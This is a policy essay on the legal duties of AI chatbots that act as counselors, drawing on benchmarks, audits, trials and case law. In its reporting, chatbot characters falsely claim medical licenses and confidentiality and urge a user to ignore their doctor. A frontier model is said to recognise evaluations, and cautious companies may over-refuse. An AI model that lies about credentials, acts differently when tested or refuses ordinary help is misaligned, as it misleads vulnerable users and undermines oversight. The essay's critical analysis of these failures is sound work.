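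Transluce found that newer models respond much better to users in obvious crisis, but most were still too willing to help with creative writing about suicide or with farewell notes, even when the user was clearly distressed. A model that recognizes a crisis when someone talks about it can therefore miss it when the same person asks for help with a task. This matters for a general-purpose assistant because people mostly bring it tasks. Transluce's conversations averaged about 20 messages, so they are closer to one of Ruth's evenings than to her full two months.

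Referral remains a weak point. Voss (2026), in *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions*, describes DistressBench, a test by the AI company Scale AI. In 35% of conversations, not 35% of chatbots as the headline claims, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google recognized the user's distress but did not direct the user to help such as a crisis line. The problem was worst in multi-turn conversations, where the models offered empathy instead. In the *Curbside Chatbots* study, by contrast, 95% of replies to single messages from patients and relatives recommended a professional. The two tests used different cases, but the results would fit a pattern in which models refer people when they first describe a problem and later offer sympathy instead.

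Ruth's first month involved no emergency, so most of these tests would not cover it. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a test that also covers everyday problems, including difficult relationships. More than 80 licensed mental health experts helped develop it. OpenAI has a stake in the results, but the benchmark is open, so others can examine the cases.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes what may be the published test closest to the sixty-first night. The test uses conversations that can reveal as a whole that the user may intend harm, though typically no single message does. OpenAI also ran it with a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations, and reported significant gains over earlier models. A provider that can combine such signs in a test would find it hard to argue that it could not have noticed a pattern over sixty nights.

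### Checks on the product people use

Benchmarks usually leave out the app around the model. Hengesbach and Winters (2026) tested the app itself for *No license required*, a report for two consumer groups. They chose five of the most-used therapist and psychiatrist characters on Character.AI and held an open-ended conversation with each, posing as a user who took antidepressants.

The characters at first discouraged the user from stopping the medication abruptly. Two of them later supported tapering off it under the chatbot's supervision and gave the user a personal schedule. One of those two also urged the user to ignore their doctor. All five claimed that the conversations were confidential, although the company's terms allowed it to share user data. The service also sent follow-up emails to bring the user back, which a test of the model alone would have missed.

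One clear example is enough to prove that a product broke the duty of competence or lied about confidentiality, but a test like this can't show how often that happens. Five conversations also can't prove that a duty is met. Even if all five had gone well, the failure rate could still have been as high as 45%.

Investigators can use undercover accounts to check what an assistant shows its users. Pennsylvania's investigator needed only one chat to find a false medical license. Investigators can also check whether a crisis banner appears, whether its number works and whether the assistant explains its limits early on. They can't see who reads the conversations afterward, and they can't safely test escalation to the police, because a tester who pretends to be planning an attack might bring armed officers to someone's door. The provider could prevent this if it knew about the test, but then the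 test would no longer be undercover.

Only an audit of the provider's records can verify confidentiality, by checking which employees opened which conversations. An audit can also show whether a flag reached a reviewer and what the reviewer did. The Raines' complaint illustrates what such records might contain. They allege that OpenAI's systems recorded their son using ChatGPT for an average of 3.7 hours a day by March 2025, and that 67% of his conversations included mental health themes. Yet the company's moderation system allegedly rated the last photograph he uploaded, which showed preparations for suicide, at 0% for self-harm risk. An auditor who had found both the usage data and that rating while he was alive could have asked why nobody was reviewing the whole record.

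Companies already measure real conversations. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that an update to GPT-5 had reduced replies that fell short of its mental health standards by 65% in recent use. This estimate is a better guide to ordinary use than an adversarial test, but it gives only the relative change. A fall from 10% to 3.5% and a fall from 1% to 0.35% are both reductions of 65%. An outside auditor would need the absolute rate and a sample that the company had not chosen. The auditor would also have to read conversations that people believed were private, or work from anonymized patterns like those sent to Transluce. Such patterns protect users better, but an auditor could not use them to judge how the assistant treated Ruth.

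Incident reports start from harm that someone has noticed, so Ruth's kind transcript would probably lead to one only if she died and her family found it. The reports are good at revealing failures that test designers did not imagine, such as the alleged philosophy mentor in Mathias Habib's case. They can support a claim that a provider breached its duty to one user, but they cannot show that it generally meets that duty, because nobody knows how many similar conversations ended well or went unreported.

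Reports required by law would at least be regular. California's yearly reports will show that a company has a crisis protocol and issues referrals, but not whether the referrals were timely or whether the assistant asked the right questions first. If the number of referrals doubled, the cause might be more users in distress, a more sensitive filter or more users overall.

### Do better scores mean safer users?

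None of the benchmarks measures what happens to real people. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes an August 2026 review in *npj Digital Medicine* that examined 119 papers on the mental health harms of chatbots and listed 22 types of harm. The reviewers concluded that it remains unclear how often false statements, bias and excessive agreement occur and how they affect users. A model that agrees with users less may well be safer, but researchers have not yet shown how much safer.

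A randomized trial could answer this question for some outcomes. Hengesbach and Winters mention a study in which people who used a specially designed therapy bot reported less anxiety and depression. That result supports only that bot, not general-purpose assistants. Deaths by suicide are much harder to study because they are rare, at about 14 per 100,000 Americans each year. A trial would need roughly 2.5 million people in each group to detect a 20% reduction from that rate within a year. A large provider has enough users, but it could hardly justify withholding a safety feature it believed in from half of them. Researchers will probably have to study earlier steps instead, such as whether people who received a referral contacted anyone.

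Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. OpenAI warns that a lack of observed failures in GPT-6 Astra does not show that the model is reliable in every setting, partly because there is evidence that it can recognize evaluations. The warning is not specific to counseling tests, and a model can recognize a test without changing its behavior.

Simulated patients may be easy to recognize. They often reveal their despair in orderly steps, without typing errors or questions about everyday matters such as an electricity bill. An assistant that had learned to be especially careful with such users would ask them about suicide but might not ask Ruth. Basing tests on how real people write should reduce this problem, but the only direct check is to compare test results with a sample of real conversations.

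### A plan for verifying one duty

Asking about suicide is a good duty to start with, because two readers of a transcript can usually agree on whether the assistant asked. When a user expresses hopelessness without mentioning suicide, the assistant could be required to ask in plain words, within its next two replies, whether they are thinking of killing themselves.

Clinicians with no ties to the provider would write 300 different cases and keep them secret. Each case would cover ten sessions on different days, mostly about ordinary matters, with a sentence like "I don't see the point of going on" in the last one. A language model would play the user through ordinary accounts in the consumer app, with memory turned on. Two clinicians would then read each final session separately, and a third would settle disagreements. The first two would need about 50 hours in total, at five minutes a reading.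 Running 30 cases ten times each would take less work but give much weaker evidence, because an assistant that mishandles a case once will probably mishandle it again.

The assistant would pass if it failed to ask in no more than 8 of the 300 cases. That mark gives an assistant that really fails 5% of the time little chance of passing:

| True failure rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 1% | over 99% |
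| 2% | 85% |
| 3% | 45% |
| 5% | 3% |

An assistant could pass by asking everyone about suicide, so the plan also needs 100 conversations that do not call for the question. These would include the man whose manager humiliated him and the novelist writing about a despairing widower. The assistant should ask in no more than 10 of the 100. This standard can be looser than the first because an unnecessary question does little harm.

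To check whether the assistant behaves differently when it recognizes a test, an independent auditor would apply the same requirement to 300 real conversations containing similar statements, with identifying details removed. If the assistant asked in 98% of the tests but only 80% of the real conversations, the test result should not count.

How strict the pass mark should be is a policy question. More than a million ChatGPT users a week may show explicit signs of suicidal planning, and failing 5% of them would mean failing more than 50,000 people every week. A regulator could require no failures on the same 300 cases. Passing would show with 95% confidence that the true failure rate was below about 1%, but an assistant that really failed only 0.5% of the time would be rejected in more than three tests out of four. Whatever the mark, the provider would have to repeat the test with new cases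 whenever it changed the model or its standing instructions, since changing the instructions alone moved Fable 5.1 from 60% to 94%.

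## Which standard works better in the hard cases?

The functional-role standard works better for people who come to depend on an assistant that never claimed to be a counselor, while the claimed-role standard works better for people who trust a false credential for a single conversation. Product liability can help both groups, but only after an injury.

### Six cases

| Case | Functional-role standard | Claimed-role standard | Product liability |
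|---|---|---|---|
| A character claims a false medical license | Counselor's duty only if the user keeps coming back or is in acute danger | Professional's duty from the first message | Only if a defect led to an injury |
| Ruth uses a general-purpose assistant every night | Counselor's duty | Ordinary care | Strong if the replies made her worse, weak if they were merely inadequate |
| A man sends one sad message | Ordinary care, unless he is in acute danger | Ordinary care | Only if a defect led to an injury |
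| A self-help app says it is not therapy | Counselor's duty if the app responds to the individual | Ordinary care | Covers harmful exercises and missing safety features |
| A novelist asks for a fictional therapist | No counselor's duty | Professional's duty if a court takes the character literally | Only if a defect led to an injury |
| Clinicians supervise the product | Counselor's duty | Counselor's duty | Covers the software, not the clinicians' judgment |

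The false license is the one case where the functional-role standard clearly does worse. Suppose a user believes that a character like Pennsylvania's "Emilie" is licensed, asks it once whether to stop taking an antidepressant, and stops. Under the functional-role standard, the company would owe the user no counselor's duty, because one question doesn't make a counseling relationship. The claimed-role standard would require a doctor's care. But it would also require that care for a fan who only wanted a story about a psychiatrist, unless courts limited the duty to users who could reasonably believe the claim.

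The claimed-role standard doesn't protect Ruth, because her assistant never claimed to be a counselor. The functional-role standard does, but it would also cover a man who writes every night about his divorce, has good friends and a therapist, and likes to think aloud. He would have to put up with some questions he doesn't need. The provider would have the larger burden, since it would owe the same care to everyone whose conversations look like Ruth's.

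None of the three standards requires a counselor's response to the man who sent one sad message, and that is the right result. If he had mentioned a plan to kill himself, the claimed-role standard would still not require one, and the functional-role standard would protect him only through its exception for acute danger.

Woebot is a good example of the self-help app. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* describes a guided program based on cognitive behavioral therapy, with a chatbot that is "explicitly not a human or a therapist". Its two-week trial with 160 people compared a rules-based version with one that used generative AI. A rules-based program follows paths its designers laid out in advance, much like a workbook, so a counselor's duties would burden its maker for little benefit. A generative version can respond to whatever the user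 writes, and a user who gets worse has a better claim to a counselor's attention. The claimed-role standard would treat the two versions alike because they have the same label.

The functional-role standard imposes no counselor's duties in the novelist's case because the distress belongs to her character. A claimed-role standard, read literally, would make her provider responsible for the character's invented credentials. A user who hides real despair in a story could be unprotected under all three standards, because a provider can miss the despair without being careless.

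The worst flaw in the claimed-role standard is that it rewards companies for doing less, as the case of the product supervised by clinicians shows. *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes Kai, a conversational platform for mental health on which software flags signs of acute distress and licensed clinicians review the flags. Under that standard, a company that hires clinicians and advertises the fact takes on a counselor's duties, while a competitor that hires none and disclaims the role owes only ordinary care, even if its users are just as ill. The functional-role standard removes this reward, though courts would have to avoid blaming clinicians for messages they had no chance to see.

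### Obligations that come from design

The simplest argument for the functional-role standard is that a company can quickly change a label without changing anything that happens to Ruth. *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (Lange, March 2026), a philosophy paper, offers a deeper argument. It starts from the idea that someone who deliberately leads another person to rely on them takes on obligations. A financial adviser who spends months drawing out a client's fears and family troubles can't then escape her obligations by saying she never promised anything. If her firm wrote the scripts she used to win the client's trust, the firm has obligations too.

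An AI provider is in the firm's position, because it designs the memory, warmth and personal attention that lead users to rely on the product. Lange concludes that a designer must either support the expectations it cultivates or not cultivate them. A disclaimer in the terms of service doesn't cancel this obligation, because the expectations come from how the product behaves in conversation, which the disclaimer doesn't change.

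The provider can also rewrite the assistant's personality overnight, a kind of control that no outsider has over a human friendship. The user can't hold anyone to account for this within the conversation, because the assistant didn't make the decision. In February 2023, an update to the companion app Replika removed sexual role-play, and users found their companions "cold" and "distant". Lange therefore recommends that companies give notice of updates that change a personality, let users opt out for a time, and help them move on when a service closes. A company should also not let its product say "I'll always be here for you" unless it is willing to keep that promise.

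Ruth's provider built a general tool, not a companion, so the argument applies less strongly to it. But Lange calls it "constructive cultivation" when a provider can foresee that people will use its assistant as a companion and changes nothing. That provider must either design the assistant to disengage from such use or accept the obligations that follow.

This choice is the weak point for anyone who wants Ruth to get better care, because a provider could comply by ending the conversations. That might be acceptable in the first week if the assistant also told her where else to go. By the sixtieth night she depends on the assistant, and ending the conversations would break an expectation that the provider allowed to form, so a provider that waits that long should no longer have that option.

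Reliance may also support only some of a counselor's duties. Ruth expects the assistant to listen, to remember and to keep what she says private, but she may not expect it to ask about suicide. Her reliance is therefore a better reason to require continuity and honesty than to require risk assessment. A duty to assess risk also has to rest on her vulnerability, since a person in despair is badly placed to judge whether the help is any good, and on what the provider knows, if its own systems have already flagged her messages.

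*What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, 2026) draws on research suggesting that people treat a chatbot's answers as coming from a competent partner even when they know it is automated. This weakens the argument a provider might make that adults who know they are talking to software can look after themselves. *Irresponsible Counselors* (Bertina and Shakeri, 2026) adds that users feel understood while responsibility is spread among model designers, service companies, regulators and the users themselves. Although a legal duty could not make a chatbot understand its users, it would settle who is accountable for the advice.

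The argument from design works less well for fiction. Lange exempts novels and games because they don't cultivate the norms of a personal relationship through sustained two-way engagement, but the novelist's role-play is sustained and two-way. Asking whose distress it is gives a clearer answer in her case.

### Digital fiduciaries

A fiduciary must act loyally in another person's interest, as a lawyer must for a client. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, May 2026) proposes a similar duty for conversational AI. Like Lange, Erickson bases the duty on design. In Erickson's view, when a company makes a system that behaves like a human adviser, it takes on some of an adviser's responsibilities.

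The proposal has three main parts. The assistant would have to act in good faith in the user's best interest, so it could not prolong conversations when doing so would harm the user's mental health. It would also have to disclose conflicts of interest. If a user asked about loans, for example, it would have to mention any money the company had received from payday lenders. Finally, the company could not harm users by selling or sharing what they say.

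These duties would help Ruth in ways that a counselor's skill would not. If the provider found that warm replies at eleven at night kept people subscribed but made them lonelier, loyalty would require it to change the replies. But an assistant could put Ruth's interests first and still not know to ask about suicide. A fiduciary duty would therefore have to come with a standard of care, and courts would again have to decide whether to compare the assistant with a counselor.

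Erickson expects critics to say that nobody holds a hammer to a duty of loyalty, and replies convincingly that a hammer doesn't give personal advice on every part of life and that the duty would fall on the company anyway. Erickson's reply to the objection that the plan is infeasible is weaker. It points out that law firms and medical offices could have made the same complaint, yet they meet their duties. But they can do so partly because their staff are trained and licensed and see a limited number of people.

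The hardest objection concerns autonomy. An assistant that decides what is best for users might refuse to discuss vaping, or lecture Ruth about her marriage. Erickson would let the assistant warn and advise but have it refuse only egregious requests, weighing how severe, likely and immediate the harm is and whether it affects other people. Those considerations are sensible, but they leave difficult cases to judgment, such as Ruth's refusal to call anyone on the sixty-first night.

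A company's managers also owe loyalty to the company, which may want Ruth to keep paying. Law firm owners want their clients to keep paying too, but the firm's duties to clients limit what the owners can ask for. The fiduciary rule would likewise have to take priority over the managers' loyalty to the company, or it would add little.

### What the trials found

The case against strict duties depends heavily on how much the assistants help people, because a rule that makes companies withdraw them would also take away any help they provide. Several randomized trials have tested whether they help.

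The best-known trial, from 2025, tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot built at Dartmouth. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) describes the trial's design and safety record, and Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports the changes in symptoms. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compares ChatMind, an AI therapy app, with ordinary ChatGPT. *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues) reports the largest trial, which tested Kai.

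Two other studies were less encouraging. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* covers the app Wysa, which patients in Britain's National Health Service used while waiting for therapy. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial of a maternal health chatbot that was not a therapy product.

| Chatbot | Sample | Comparison | Result |
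|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot | 210 US adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder | Waiting list | Users' depression symptoms fell 51%, anxiety 31%, and concerns about weight and body image 19%; all three groups did better than the waiting list |
| ChatGPT and ChatMind | 147 adults not in psychiatric treatment | No chatbot | Depression lower by 0.44 standard deviations with ChatGPT and 0.47 with ChatMind; no significant effect on anxiety or well-being |
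| Kai | 995 Israeli students in distress | Group therapy or waiting list | Anxiety about 2.2 points lower than in either group, on a 21-point scale; depression 2.0 points lower than on the waiting list, on a 27-point scale |
| Wysa | 76 London patients waiting for therapy | Waiting without the app | Depression changed by 2.62 points with the app and 2.59 without it |
| Maternal health chatbot | 400 pregnant people and new parents from minority groups | Monthly children's books | No significant difference in anxiety or depression after a year |

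Therabot's percentages measure drops from users' own starting scores, so they overstate its effect if people on the waiting list also improved. The senior author, Nicholas Jacobson, called the results comparable to outpatient therapy, but the trial had no therapy group to compare them with.

There are also reasons to be cautious about Kai's advantage. In the fuller report, which covers 977 students, average anxiety scores fell by 0.9 points among Kai's users and rose by about 1.2 in both comparison groups, so more than half of the difference came from the comparison groups getting worse. Group therapy did no better for anxiety than the waiting list, which makes Kai's advantage over it less impressive than it sounds. Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* notes that students rated their own symptoms and that about 35% were missing at the follow-up. The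 lead author, Anat Shoshani, is chief psychologist at Kai's company, according to HCPLive.

The ChatGPT trial is the most relevant to Ruth, because people talked to a general-purpose assistant about whatever bothered them. It mostly used GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine used. Kuta and colleagues found no significant difference between ChatGPT and the purpose-built app on any measure. But they asked for only three conversations a week for three weeks, and they treated the comparison between ChatGPT and no chatbot as exploratory. They had no reports of safety incidents, but with 60 people assigned to ChatGPT, the true rate could still be up to about 5%, so the trial provides little evidence about rare disasters.

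Reviews that combine trials find a small average benefit for depression. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes a review of 20 trials of generative AI, in which the average benefit for depression was 0.21 standard deviations. At that size, about 58% of chatbot users would have fewer symptoms than the average person in the comparison group, compared with 50% if the chatbots had no effect. But zero could not be ruled out under a stricter calculation, the effect on anxiety was not statistically significant, and 14 of the 20 trials had a high risk of bias.

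Other reviews give larger but equally uncertain figures. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* found an effect of 0.40 on depression across ten studies and almost none on anxiety. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* found an effect of 0.46 across 11 trials, with a range that included no effect. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* found that chatbots did better than little or no support among university students, but not reliably better than other conversational programs.

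So the average benefit for depression is probably real but small. That weakens the claim that strict duties would deprive the public of an effective treatment. Ruth could still lose a lot, though, because trials measure average symptoms over a few weeks and she has nobody else to tell.

### The case against a counselor's full duties

Under the functional-role standard, it is unclear exactly when the duty begins, since no single night marks the start of Ruth's counseling. This vagueness matters more because the provider gains a little from a conversation that helps Ruth but may lose a great deal from one that goes badly. If the assistant refuses to talk, most of the harm falls on Ruth. A cautious company would therefore refuse too often, which is what the majority feared in *Nally*. Courts could treat an abrupt refusal as abandonment once a user relies on the assistant, but this would give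 companies a reason to refuse even earlier.

Refusals would do the most harm to people with no alternative. Dartmouth quotes Jacobson's estimate that the United States has 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* reports that 80% of surveyed users had a positive attitude toward conversations with chatbots for support, and 11% had had negative experiences. A survey of users can't count people who were harmed and stopped, or who died, but a rule that ended the service would take away something many people value.

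A counselor's duties also assume a counselor's training and supervision. The Therabot team watched for trouble among its 106 users. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and corrected 13 inappropriate replies. At the same rate, a million users would need about 140,000 safety interventions in eight weeks. If each took half an hour, about 220 full-time clinicians could handle them.

Finding the inappropriate replies is harder, because someone has to read the conversations. At an hour per user, that would take more than 3,000 clinicians for every million users. Strangers would also read everything Ruth wrote, so the duty to supervise would conflict with the duty of confidentiality.

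These figures probably overstate what most users need, since Therabot's users had serious conditions. Even so, if a tenth of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users turned to it for support and needed help as often as Therabot's users did, OpenAI would need about 20,000 clinicians for the safety interventions alone. That is a strong reason not to give an AI assistant all of a counselor's duties. It is a weaker argument against requiring it to ask about suicide or suggest a doctor, since neither takes any staff.

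### Duties that rise with reliance and risk

Nunnelley (2026), a law professor writing about Canada, argues in *The urgent need for AI mental health regulation after Tumbler Ridge* that chatbots "need not be regulated quite like therapists" but that company policy is not enough. Nunnelley considers laws on online content a poor model because a person who confides in a chatbot is in a kind of relationship. A duty to report threats would be only part of the answer. Human therapists also have duties about privacy, consent, standards of care and the patient's best interest, which together make it safe to confide in them.

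Such a regime could add duties the longer a person uses the assistant. The man with one sad message would get ordinary care. The assistant would have to explain its limits to Ruth in her first week and, by her second month, ask her about suicide, suggest help and return to the subject. If anyone disclosed a suicide plan, the assistant would have to ask about suicide and refer them to help at once, however new they were.

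Negligence law already relates care to risk. In 1947, Judge Learned Hand suggested that a defendant should take a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. A user's reliance on the assistant raises that probability. Suppose a typical user has friends or a doctor who would notice a crisis 70% of the time, so a crisis that the assistant misses goes unnoticed 30% of the time. Ruth has told nobody, so a crisis that the assistant misses will almost certainly go unnoticed, which makes the same mistake more than three times as dangerous for her.

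A company might evade the scheme by keeping each user below the threshold, for instance by wiping the assistant's memory every week. Measuring reliance by how often a user logs in would prevent this, since the company would still have those records after a wipe. It would also address part of the worry about surveillance, because no one would have to read the user's messages.

A more troubling objection is that duties that increase with use could make it most expensive to serve the people who benefit most. In the Kai results, students with high loneliness used the assistant about twice as much as those with low loneliness, and also improved more. If that holds elsewhere, companies might cap how much lonely people can use their assistants. The best reply is that a careless assistant could also harm these people most. A legislature could weaken the incentive to cap use by keeping the added duties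 inexpensive, such as questions and referrals, and requiring human review only when there are signs of danger.

### Safe harbors for tested products

A safe harbor protects a company from some liability if it meets set conditions, as Utah's affirmative defense does for companies that file a safety policy and follow it. A stronger version would require an independent test of how the product behaves.

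Companies have a good argument for some protection. The Raines' complaint uses OpenAI's own published test scores against it. Without protection, a company that tests thoroughly creates more evidence for its opponents than one that tests little.

An assistant could pass a test like the 300-case one on asking about suicide and still fail thousands of people a week. Full immunity would leave their families with no claim and the company with little reason to improve anything the test didn't cover.

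A narrower safe harbor would answer most of this objection. If a product passed the test, courts could presume that the company had been careful about the behavior the test measured. A family could rebut that presumption by showing that the company knew their relative was in danger or had changed the product since the test. For the remaining cases, a legislature could set up a fund financed by a small fee per user. In the United States, a similar federal program compensates people injured by vaccines, and manufacturers have broad protection from lawsuits.

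### A bar on independent AI counseling

States could instead allow AI counseling only under a licensed clinician's supervision. The Therabot trial offers some support for this. Its first author, Michael Heinz, said that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health". Clinicians supervised both Therabot and Kai in their trials, so the benefits found there are poor evidence for software alone.

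Illinois goes further than such a bar by forbidding licensed therapists to let AI communicate therapeutically with clients. Therapists there apparently could not offer clients a product like Kai, even if they reviewed every flag. That rule bans the kind of service with the most encouraging evidence, yet the Act may not cover a general-purpose assistant with no clinicians.

Banning only unsupervised counseling avoids this mistake but doesn't solve the problem of access. With 1,600 patients for every provider, requiring supervision could create a waiting list, which Ruth would probably never join. Supporters can reply, correctly, that a clinician who reviews flags can cover far more people than one who holds weekly sessions. The figures from Therabot suggest that this is feasible, but the number of clinicians would still limit how many people a service could take.

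Under such a bar, a general-purpose assistant would have to refer Ruth to a supervised service when her conversations turned into counseling. Ghosh and colleagues favor task-specific tools over general chatbots for related reasons. In the trial by Kuta and colleagues, the purpose-built app relieved depression no better than ChatGPT, so switching might not make her feel better faster. But it would give her someone who had agreed to be responsible for her, if she was willing to start again with a stranger.
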